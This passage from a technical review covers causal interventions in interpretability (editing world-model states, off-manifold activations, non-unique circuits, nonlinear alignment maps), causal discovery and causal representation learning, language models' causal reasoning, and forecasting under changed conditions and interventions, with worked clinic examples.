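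An effect on the next layer or the next frame may fade. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, therefore tested whether one edit could redirect a whole simulated future. Their model keeps a running internal state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train the model on ordinary trajectories and on others in which an object's velocity suddenly changes.
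2. Record how the internal state differs between matched trajectories with and without the change, and find a few directions that capture most of the difference.
3. Fit a simple formula that converts the current physical state and a requested change of velocity into amounts to add along those directions.
4. Apply the edit once, then let the model run for 12 steps with no new observations and no further correction.
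5. Compare the result with the simulator's true altered trajectory, and with no edit, random edits and edits meant for a different target.

Four was the smallest number of directions that met the criteria fixed in advance. The procedure also passed on newly trained copies of the model, under a rule that required success in at least two of three. The same directions and formula worked for changing both components of an object's velocity at once, although the formula had been fitted only to changes in one component at a time. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity. The evidence therefore supports a way to edit velocity in this model, which had seen such changes in training, but not a general ability to edit its physics.

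A follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), traced where the edit went. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of it, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions. However, the model's equations predict how small changes along those directions move from step to step. The predicted directions captured 86.9% to 97.4% of the edit after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. Restarting the model from the predicted edit preserved much of the edit's effect on later steps.

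Checking only where the edit was made would suggest that it had vanished, even though the simulated object was still following its new path. The reverse happened in Othello-GPT, where a later layer could restore the original disc. Testing whether an edit persists therefore requires checking the output over time as well as the edited directions.

### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put a network into a state that no input would cause. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and real inputs produce the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough swaps of this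 kind will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured how far three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, move activations outside their natural range.

Setting an activation to a value it never takes on real inputs can mislead researchers about what the model uses. For example, a unit might respond only when some activation exceeds 3, while on real inputs that activation never exceeds 2. Multiplying the activation by 15, as some published experiments have done with features, switches the unit on. The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, but through a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

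A departure from natural activations does no harm if the later layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues also stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. In the OR network, switching on h1 alone creates a state that never occurs naturally, but that state is needed to tell OR from AND. The edit supports the claim that h1 can produce the output, but not the claim that h1 alone produces it on ordinary inputs.

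One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while learning which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues did this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without losing accuracy on the swaps. They present the method as a first step because it makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A remedy that takes less work is to measure how far an edited activation is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a normal distribution to a component's ordinary activations and flags an edited activation more than 2 units from the mean, after allowing for the spread in each direction. It treats a flagged edit as potentially serious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs.

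The threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single number but much too strict for a long vector. If a component has 64 roughly normal activations, an ordinary input typically lies about √64 = 8 units from the average, so the check would flag nearly everything. A better threshold would be based on natural activations that were not used to fit the distribution. The size of an effect can't distinguish a spurious pathway from a real one, because a real cause should also have a large effect.

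### Redundant pathways and rival circuits

The simplest way to handle redundancy is to switch components on as well as off, and to edit suspected copies together. Four edits are enough in the OR network, but ten suspected copies can be combined in 1,023 ways, so a null result from removing one component at a time remains weak evidence. If switching on a component changes the output, that finding holds even if a second copy exists, although the component then can't be called the only place where the fact is stored.

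Non-uniqueness is harder to deal with. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

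Other networks had the same problem. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The practical disagreement is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest. One circuit may be another with extra parts that make no difference, and XOR has only four noiseless inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, so richer tasks may help. But a failure to intervene does not explain the result, because the alignments had passed the strict swap test.

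They discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the effects of edits. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics describe motion differently but predict the same results. Someone who wants a single explanation can require more of it, for example that it account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving parts out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and it is unclear why one extra neuron should disqualify a completely different algorithm.

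Another reply is to stop looking for a unique alignment and ask which interpretations are equivalent, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does. That seems sensible for claims that are true of every interpretation in an equivalence class, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which neurons to edit.

A related problem arises when two inputs are always equal. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model in which only the first input determines the output, yet a formally valid abstraction can identify the second as the cause. A commenter proposed adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The essay's author replied that the explanation would then predict correctly but still misdescribe the mechanism. Stating the condition is still useful, because a reader can then see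 that testing the model on unequal inputs would expose the mistake.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it.

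Intuitively, such a map can work as a lookup table. If a layer preserves the whole input, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output. The swap test then succeeds whatever the network normally computes.

The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but the experiments also found alignment in networks that could not. One task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, where the right completion is the recipient's name. Small Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this task when the maps were flexible. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the solution. Some small trained models aligned less well than the random ones.

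Running the search on a random network serves the same purpose as giving a probe a control task. If the search succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what the network learned.

The first of two main replies is to require linear maps. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks have them. On this view, anyone explaining what a network computes must also specify which operations on its activations count as evidence.

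Restricting the map to be linear helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the result reflects what the network uses. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Whether a variable looks linear can also depend on how the researcher labels it, as happened with Othello-GPT.

The second reply is to test generalisation. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map's accuracy on the test sentences was low. A map that follows the network's real mechanism should have a better chance on new inputs than a lookup table, which fails on entries it has never seen. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In practice, a result would be convincing if the map were simple, failed on a network with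 random weights and succeeded on new kinds of input.

### A real cause and a false picture

All these experiments establish causes inside the network. Suppose the network trained only on the clinic's treatment and recovery records stores treatment as an internal variable t, and a researcher proposes that it follows the algorithm "treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 20 points". Copying t from an untreated patient's run into a treated patient's run raises the output from 0.50 to 0.70, and the reverse swap lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50. Every swap matches the algorithm, including swaps on new patients. The copied activations occur naturally, and the network has no second copy of t.

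The algorithm correctly describes the network but is wrong about the clinic, where treatment helps. Interchange intervention accuracy compares the network with the algorithm without using any patient's response to treatment. In Othello, the researchers could check the edited network's moves against the rules of the game, but a hospital has no comparable list of what each treatment does.

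## Recovering the causal variables and the causal graph

Checking a model's picture of the clinic requires knowing what causes what there. If nobody knows, researchers can try to recover it from data, which involves two separate tasks. Causal discovery is the task of finding the arrows between variables that people have already measured. The clinic's records have columns for severity, treatment and recovery, so only the arrows are missing. Causal representation learning is the task of finding the variables themselves. For example, a robot's camera records thousands of pixel values, and a variable such as the position of the red block has to be inferred from them.

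### Graphs that observation can't tell apart

Suppose three yes-or-no variables have the causal graph X → Y → Z. X is a fair coin flip, Y matches X with probability 0.8, and Z matches Y with probability 0.8. X and Z are associated, because Z is 1 in 68% of cases where X is 1 and in 32% of cases where X is 0. But X and Z are independent given Y, because Z is 1 in 80% of cases where Y is 1 and in 20% of cases where Y is 0, whatever the value of X.

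The same table of frequencies results from flipping the coin for Z and running the chain backwards (X ← Y ← Z), or from flipping it for Y and letting X and Z each match Y (X ← Y → Z). This is because

P(x)·P(y | x)·P(z | y) = P(z)·P(y | z)·P(x | y) = P(y)·P(x | y)·P(z | y).

All three are ways of writing P(x, y)·P(y, z)/P(y).

In the graph X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent overall but dependent given Y, the reverse of the pattern in the other graphs. Suppose X and Z are separate fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Knowing X doesn't help predict Z. But among cases where Y is 1, Z must be 1 if X is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if X is 1.

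An experiment on Y distinguishes the graphs that observation alone can't distinguish. In all four examples, X and Z each equal 1 with probability 1/2 before any intervention.

| Graph | P(X = 1) under do(Y = 1) | P(Z = 1) under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Kori and Russo use the standard criterion, under which two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third variable.

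At the clinic, all three variables are connected to each other, so there can be no v-structure. Six graphs, one for each possible causal order, imply the same independences (none). One experiment would still identify the right graph if there are no hidden common causes. If assigning treatment by coin flip leaves severity unchanged but changes recovery, severity must come before treatment and treatment before recovery, which fits only one of the six orders.

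### Three assumptions and how they fail

The PC algorithm, a common discovery procedure, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either overall or given some of the others. It then looks for v-structures and adds the arrowheads that follow from them. The algorithm works only under three assumptions.

The Markov assumption is that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects. The assumption can fail when a variable is measured poorly. Suppose Y in the chain X → Y → Z is an infection, and the records contain only the result of a test that is wrong 10% of the time. Among patients who test positive, 78% of those with X = 1 have Z = 1, compared with 62% of those with X = 0. The test result doesn't fully account for the link between X and Z, so an algorithm that relies on the assumption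 connects them directly, although X affects Z only through Y.

Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. It fails when two influences cancel. Suppose the clinic's doctors treated severe patients with probability 0.6 and mild ones with probability 0.4, while the treatment still raised everyone's chance of recovery by 10 points. The recovery rates would be

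- treated: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60
- untreated: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60

Treatment and recovery now look independent overall, but they are dependent given severity. The PC algorithm therefore outputs a v-structure in which treatment and recovery both cause severity. It misses the arrow from treatment to recovery, which matters most, and reverses the other two. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with 1,000 patients a difference of up to about 6 points is hard to tell from zero.

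The third assumption, causal sufficiency, rules out hidden confounders. If a hidden factor determines both treatment and recovery, the algorithm will connect them even if neither affects the other. Kori and Russo's own account also requires that any common cause that matters be recorded or inferred from the observations. Some methods drop this assumption, including Fast Causal Inference, which returns a partial ancestral graph. Park and Lee use such graphs to work out which actions are still worth trying. When a method allows for hidden causes, fewer arrows get a definite direction.

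Other methods can infer the direction of an arrow from the data by assuming more about the equations. Let X and N be separate coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0, so this error depends on Y. If the true relation is linear with independent noise, the arrow must therefore run from X to Y. If X and N were Gaussian (bell-curve) variables instead, the errors would be independent in both directions, so they would not reveal the arrow's direction.

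Methods rest on different assumptions, and none performs best on every kind of data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared classical, neural and pretrained methods on public real-world data and on simulated systems, some built at random and others modelled on real processes or scientific formulas. The rankings changed a lot between these groups, and success on random systems did not reliably carry over to the others. Simulated data can also contain accidental clues to the causal order. In many generators, variables further down that order vary more, so a method can do well just by sorting variables by their spread.

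Pretrained methods add another difficulty because the test systems may resemble those in the training data. *CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained only on synthetic systems did well on a real optical experiment and on 95 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction. These results are encouraging, but one apparatus and a set of two-variable problems are limited evidence of how well the model would work on a hospital database.

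### Why independent factors can be rotated

Finding the variables is harder. Suppose each photograph depends on the brightness of a lamp, a, and the angle of a filter, b. After rescaling, a and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(a² + b²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

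This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Since u² + v² = a² + b², the density has the same form in u and v, so they are also independent Gaussians. A network can rebuild every photograph perfectly from u and v, and no number of photographs will show that a and b are the "real" variables. But changing u while holding v fixed changes both the lamp and the filter.

If a and b are uniform rather than Gaussian, we can rule out u and v as the factors, provided the observations are linear mixtures of the factors. The points for a and b fill a square. Rotating the square gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of u forces v to be near zero, so u and v are dependent. A camera's observations are not linear mixtures, and then one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and stretch the results back into uniform variables that are independent but are not the original factors. Joshi and colleagues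 cite proofs that, in general, hidden variables cannot be recovered without labels unless there is some additional structure.

### Information that removes the rotation

Several kinds of structure would be enough to reject u and v:

| Extra information | With the true variables | With the rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| A second environment, where the lamp varies twice as widely | a and b are still independent | u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 |
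| Time, with the lamp's correlation between successive frames 0.9 and the filter's 0.5 | a now is uncorrelated with b next | u now and v next have a covariance of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 |
| Sparsity, because a certain switch affects only the lamp | The switch changes one variable | The switch changes both |

An intervention works like a new environment because it changes how one factor is distributed without changing the other factor's mechanism. The order and scale of the variables, and often their zero point, remain undetermined. This is usually harmless, since calling the lamp "variable 2" and measuring it in different units doesn't alter what happens when someone turns it up.

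However, the two factors have to behave differently. If both vary twice as widely in the second environment, or both change at the same speed, the covariances in the table are zero and the rotation is possible again. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. They can recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but cannot separate concepts that always change together, like sentiment and genre in the comedy and horror reviews.

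*Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for physics experiments. Its theorem needs r + 2 environments to recover r quantities, and these environments must narrow the range of each quantity in sufficiently different ways. An earlier theorem required that, for any two quantities, some environment select on one but not the other. This requirement is unnatural if the same quantities govern every experiment.

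They tested the method on simulated systems, scoring it by the average correlation between each recovered quantity and its true value. For a damped spring, whose two quantities are stiffness and damping, the score was 0.90 on data from the chosen environments and 0.71 on the general population. For a ball hitting a rod, the corresponding scores were 0.81 and 0.75. Three models of magnets and one from quantum field theory scored between 0.88 and 0.99, including on systems larger than any in training, but each has only one quantity to recover. The lower scores come from the spring and the ball, the only systems that test whether the method can separate causes. The method doesn't infer causal arrows between the quantities.

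### A test with real light

Most evidence for causal representation learning comes from simulations, often ones built to satisfy the method's assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a real apparatus, a light tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, two rotating polarising filters and several sensors. They set the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the filters, so they knew all five true causes. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

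They tried three methods, none of which recovered the causes consistently. They also ran each method on simulated, noise-free data from the same settings.

- Contrastive causal representation learning uses data from interventions on each cause. With 60,000 real images, its recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, compared with 0.891 on simulated images. The number of errors in the recovered graph was 7.6 on real images and 2.0 on simulated ones, and training it five times gave very different graphs.
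- A multiview method looks for causes that different sensors share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and light sensors, but it failed to recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, even though the angle sensors report them almost directly.
- CITRIS uses sequences in which the time and target of each intervention are known. Each recovered variable should match one cause, but the average R² for these matches was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

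The contrastive method assumes that causes produce images without noise. It did much better on simulated data than on real data, which suggests that noise caused its failure on the real data. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated data as on real data, so the complications of real data can't be the main reason they failed. Training difficulties or other violated assumptions may be responsible. Gamella and colleagues searched over training settings, reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted developers of two of the methods, so a simple mistake is less likely.

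The experimenters chose how the five causes depended on each other, so the test covers only how causes turn into observations. Success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere, but failure is informative because the tunnel is much simpler than most settings where people would like to use these methods. *CausalVerse* (2025) addresses the shortage of good tests differently, with realistic simulated scenes whose true causes are known.

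### What can be recovered, component by component

A causal world model combines variables, arrows, dynamics and goals, and different things can remain undetermined in each. Kori and Russo therefore argue against asking whether such a model is identifiable as a whole. Their account, applied to their robot and its two blocks, looks like this:

| Component | What may differ between acceptable models | At the robot's table |
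|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | An invertible linear mixing and a shift; with stronger assumptions, only order, scale and zero point | A coordinate may mix position and colour |
| Objects | Which slot holds which object | The blocks may swap slots |
| Properties of an object | Linear mixing within the object | The red block's position may mix with its speed, but not with the blue block's |
| Relations between objects | Scale and zero point, after the same swap of objects | "Red leans on blue" must follow the blocks to their new slots |
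| Causal graph | Any graph in the same Markov equivalence class | The direction of some arrows may stay open |
| Dynamics and effects of actions | Only the labels: translated states must lead to the same translated predictions | "Push red" must move whichever slot holds the red block |
| Goals | Nothing, once the states are translated | The same arrangement must have the same value |

The decoder, which turns the internal state back into an image, must also undo the encoder without losing anything relevant.

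Some rows are known recovery theorems. Others, including those on relations, actions and goals, are conditions that Kori and Russo impose so that the components fit together, without proving that data will satisfy them. The conditions matter because components that are each acceptable alone can still fail in combination. For example, if a model swaps the two blocks' slots but not their actions, every request to push the red block moves the blue one.

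Swapping slots is harmless because it changes only names, but two Markov-equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same action. A planner may therefore need to know more than the equivalence class. The direction of the arrows that differ between the graphs may not matter for a model that only forecasts.

### When a joint-embedding predictor finds the true state

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns related observations such as two video frames into vectors and learns to predict one vector from the other. Because it never has to predict pixels, the vectors' coordinates are loosely determined. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if the prediction error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear mixing of the vectors, as long as the predictor is changed to match.

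The variant LeJEPA pulls together the vectors of related observations while making the vectors as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution. This stops the network from reaching zero error by mapping everything to the same point. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions the best solution contains the true state, up to a rotation or reflection. In their setting the hidden factors are independent Gaussians, and each changes according to

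next value = ρ × current value + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every factor.

The proof splits each learned coordinate into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations between the two observations are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9. If a fifth of its variance is quadratic and the rest linear, the correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Any nonlinear distortion makes the vectors less predictable, so the optimum is linear. A rotation doesn't make them less predictable, because all the factors change at the same speed. The result therefore doesn't identify individual causes, and a coordinate may still mix the lamp with the filter. Klindt and colleagues show that this is good enough for planning if the planning objective depends only on quantities that a rotation preserves,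 such as distance to a goal.

They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery. Gaussian factors can't be separated once they are linearly mixed, but the aim here is to undo the camera's distortion, not to separate the factors.

In simulations, recovery was nearly perfect (R² above 0.999) with as many as 2,048 factors. Klindt and colleagues then used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles to fit the theory, but never exceeded 0.5 on movements produced by a trained controller. The 0.5 somewhat understates recovery, because it measures how much of the representation the joint angles explain. A linear readout from the representation recovered the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78 at the best gap between frames. The controller's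 movements also broke several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to non-Gaussian factors alone.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that may partly explain why a linear readout of the robot arm's second joint had an R² of just 0.01 at a gap of two frames. Factors can differ in predictability, but the least predictable must still be more predictable than any nonlinear function of the others. If one factor has a correlation of 0.9 between frames and another 0.7, the condition fails, because the square of the first has a correlation of 0.81. A network can then lower its error by encoding a nonlinear function of the first factor instead of the second factor. In the robot arm, the correlations at that gap were 0.999 and 0.996, so the condition fails, since 0.999² is about 0.998. This explanation is only suggestive,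 because the arm's movements are not Gaussian and the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Separating the effect of an action from the state

Zhang and colleagues mainly study predictors that also receive an action. They assume the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are fixed. Recovering the state is not enough to recover B.

Suppose the state is a single number z, the next state averages 0.4z + 0.5a under action a, and the controller that produced the data always chose a = z. The data then show only that the next state averages 0.9z, so the rules 0.9z and 0.9a fit as well as the true rule. If z = 1 and someone sets the action to 0, the true rule predicts 0.4, while the other two predict 0.9 and 0. More data from the same controller would not distinguish the three rules.

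The remedy is to have the action vary in ways the state doesn't explain. If this variation has variance σ² in every direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal predictor recovers the full rule, provided the state is also recoverable. But recovery is fragile when σ is small. They construct predictors whose excess error is δ on the controller's usual actions and δ/σ² on a wider range of actions. With σ = 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first. The construction shows only that such errors are possible, but experiments with four kinds of simulated observation showed the same tendency. With no independent variation, predictions were accurate for the usual actions and poor for others, and plans based on them ended far from their predicted endpoints.

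The theorem assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian variables and observations that reveal the whole state, and it recovers the state only up to a rotation. Knowing how the variables respond to actions may remove this ambiguity. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses these responses in what it describes as the first result for JEPAs that identifies each hidden variable separately.

### Language models that state causal graphs

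A language model can often produce a causal graph without seeing any data. Given the names altitude and temperature, it will draw an arrow from altitude to temperature, probably because its training text described that relationship. If it gets a table with columns named V1 and V2 instead, it has to infer the direction from the numbers, and all the limits on causal discovery apply. A correct graph with familiar variable names could come from either the training text or the data.

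Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models cannot be causal and only recite causal facts. They define a "meta" structural causal model as one whose variables encode causal facts about other models. "Altitude affects temperature" is such a fact, and text contains correlations between facts like these. They conjecture that when a language model succeeds at causal inference, it does so because its training text contained the right correlations. In their tests, the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

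This seems partly right, but it proves less than the slogan suggests. Someone who wants a correct graph may not care whether it was recalled. At the clinic, the missing fact was that severity comes before treatment, and medical text is a good source for that. Text also includes reports of experiments, so it isn't purely observational evidence about the world. But recall can't supply the structure of a system that nobody has written about.

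Xun cites mixed results from other research. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models did well on causal common sense, while Jin and colleagues found that models were close to chance at inferring causes from statements about correlations. These results are compatible, because recall helps much more with common sense than with that kind of inference. Research by Lampinen and colleagues, which Xun also cites, challenges "cannot be causal" more directly. It showed that agents trained only on passive data can learn strategies for finding causes by experiment, as long as they are allowed to intervene when tested.

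Standard benchmarks use published graphs, so it is hard to tell whether a model has inferred a graph or recalled it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) generates random graphs and matches them to pieces of CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. The variables then have meaningful names, but the whole graph is unlikely to be in a textbook. A model might still recall the arrows one at a time, since each comes from web text. The test is therefore better at detecting memorised graphs than at showing that a model can infer causes from data.

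### Experiments in synthetic worlds

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at a 2026 conference, fine-tuned language models on descriptions of invented worlds with known yes-or-no mechanisms, so the models could not rely on recall. The models learned individual mechanisms and could handle changed conditions if they had seen some examples of those conditions in training. They did poorly at combining mechanisms into new causal chains and at transferring what they had learned to related tasks. The paper concludes that the models learn local causal facts without forming an accurate model of the whole world.

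Xun's small transformers usually got the direction of an effect right when their context held only records of interventions, but often reversed it when the context held passive observations. Xun then varied the share of interventions in training from 0 to 100% while keeping the context observational. A larger share made the predicted effects stronger but their direction no more accurate, because the networks still took the direction from the observed correlation.

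The amount of observational context also affects accuracy. Xun gave the network trained on mixed records four interventional records and added one, two or four observations. In the 37 worlds where all three versions gave readable answers, it got the direction right in 31 with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. With two observations, it predicted almost no effect in 12 of its 15 failures. With four, it predicted the opposite effect in 11 of its 20 failures.

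In every training world behind these good results, X raised Y, so a network could learn to predict positive effects by default. Xun took the network trained on interventional records and tested it in 27 worlds from another benchmark where the true effect was negative. It reversed the sign in 24 of them. After retraining with both signs, it identified direction better in worlds like those in training, but it was still biased towards positive effects on the other benchmark. A network therefore learns direction reliably from interventional records only if the direction can't be predicted without them, and the result still has to be checked on worlds of another kind.

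Much of this evidence comes from older language models or networks far smaller than today's, so it is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Newer tests let models collect their own evidence. *CausalGame* (2026) asks language-model agents to identify hidden causes through interactive experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, can run effective experiments on their own.

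A model that can choose experiments can distinguish causal graphs that observational data alone cannot. Experiments also make it easier to separate reasoning from recall. For example, a test might describe an invented clinic where, contrary to medical knowledge, the treatment makes patients severely ill. A model that relies on medical knowledge will answer that severity determines treatment, while one that requests a randomised trial and uses the result will find that severity changes with treatment.

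## Forecasting under unchanged conditions, new conditions and interventions

Many people who use a learned model want a forecast and have no interest in a causal graph. Whether they still need causal knowledge depends on what will have changed by the time they use the forecast.

| What has changed | A question about the clinic | Quantity | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Will the next treated patient recover, if doctors go on choosing as before? | P(R given T) | Accuracy on new data from the same source |
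| The surroundings | Will a treated patient recover at a hospital with milder cases? | P(R given T) at the new hospital | Relations that hold at both hospitals, and data on what differs |
| Someone sets a variable | How many would recover if everyone received the treatment? | P(R given do(T = 1)) | Randomised treatment, or records plus assumptions that identify the effect |

### When association is enough

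If nothing has changed, a causal model can forecast worse than an associational one. Suppose each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), averaged over patients, so that lower is better. If nobody recorded severity, forecasting with the observed recovery rates, 50% for treated patients and 70% for untreated ones, scores 0.230. Forecasting with the rates under intervention, 65% if treated and 55% if untreated, scores 0.253, which is worse than the 0.240 from ignoring treatment and forecasting 60% for everyone.

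An outcome's effects can also predict it better than its causes do. Suppose nurses book a ride home for 90% of the patients who are getting better and 10% of the others, and the booking reaches the records before anyone notes a recovery. A forecast based only on the booking scores 0.089, while one based on severity and treatment scores 0.190 (lower is better). Similarly, the orbit network with the long context forecast better than the one from which force was easier to read.

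The test data should come from a later period than the training data. A random split of old records can't reveal that doctors have since changed how they choose treatments.

### Relations that survive a change

Suppose a second hospital books a ride home for every patient but is otherwise the same. The booking-based model forecasts a 93% chance of recovery for everyone, although only 60% recover, and its score worsens from 0.089 to 0.35. The model based on severity and treatment still scores 0.190.

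A relation is invariant across a set of environments if the same conditional probabilities hold in all of them. The chance of recovery given severity and treatment is invariant across these two hospitals, but the chance of recovery given a booked ride is not. This is because a new booking habit replaces the equation for rides in the structural causal model but not the one for recovery. So if there are no hidden confounders, an outcome's relation to its direct causes stays the same under any change except one to the outcome's own mechanism.

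One way to look for causes is therefore to collect data from several environments and keep the predictors whose relation to the outcome stays the same. This works only if the environments differ in the right ways. If both hospitals booked rides the same way, for example, the ride would pass the test. A relation that has been stable so far may also change later, for instance if a new strain of the illness alters the recovery mechanism.

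*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives an example of an unstable relation in language models. Its probes estimated a writer's proficiency in a language from a model's activations. Their average agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on unfamiliar ones. The probes appear to have relied partly on the language and topic of the texts, which were correlated with proficiency in the training data.

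### Carrying a result to another hospital

A forecast can change even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose only 20% of patients at a third hospital are severely ill, but doctors choose treatments as they do at the clinic and patients respond in the same way. About 65% of treated patients and 77% of untreated ones will recover there, instead of 50% and 70%.

Transportability is the question of whether results from one setting, together with some data from another and assumptions about how the two differ, determine the answer in the second. In this example they do. The recovery rates for severe and mild patients carry over, and the third hospital has to supply only its own share of severe patients:

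- P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80
- P(R = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

A perfect randomised trial at the original clinic would have produced estimates of 65% and 55%. Those figures are correct for the clinic but 15 points too low for the third hospital. The difference between them is the same at both sites only because treatment adds 10 points for both severe and mild patients. If it helped only severe patients, its average effect would be smaller where fewer patients are severe.

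If the third hospital has never measured severity, its recovery rate under a treat-everyone policy could lie anywhere from 40% (all severe) to 90% (all mild). Park and Lee derive bounds of this kind for cases where the data only partly determine the answer, and use them to rule out actions that can't be the best. The bounds are reliable only if the assumptions behind them are correct. If the third hospital also had worse nursing, which nobody recorded, the 80% forecast would be too high, and no amount of data from the original clinic would reveal the error.

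### Forecasting an intervention

A model of the original clinic's records forecasts that 50% of treated patients will recover, but 65% would recover if the clinic treated everyone. The forecast is lower because doctors currently treat mostly severe patients. Collecting more records would only bring the forecast closer to 50%.

In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) warns against treating a model's success at continuing a recorded sequence as evidence that it can predict the effects of interventions. Better tests replace the recorded action with another or intervene on an object in the scene.

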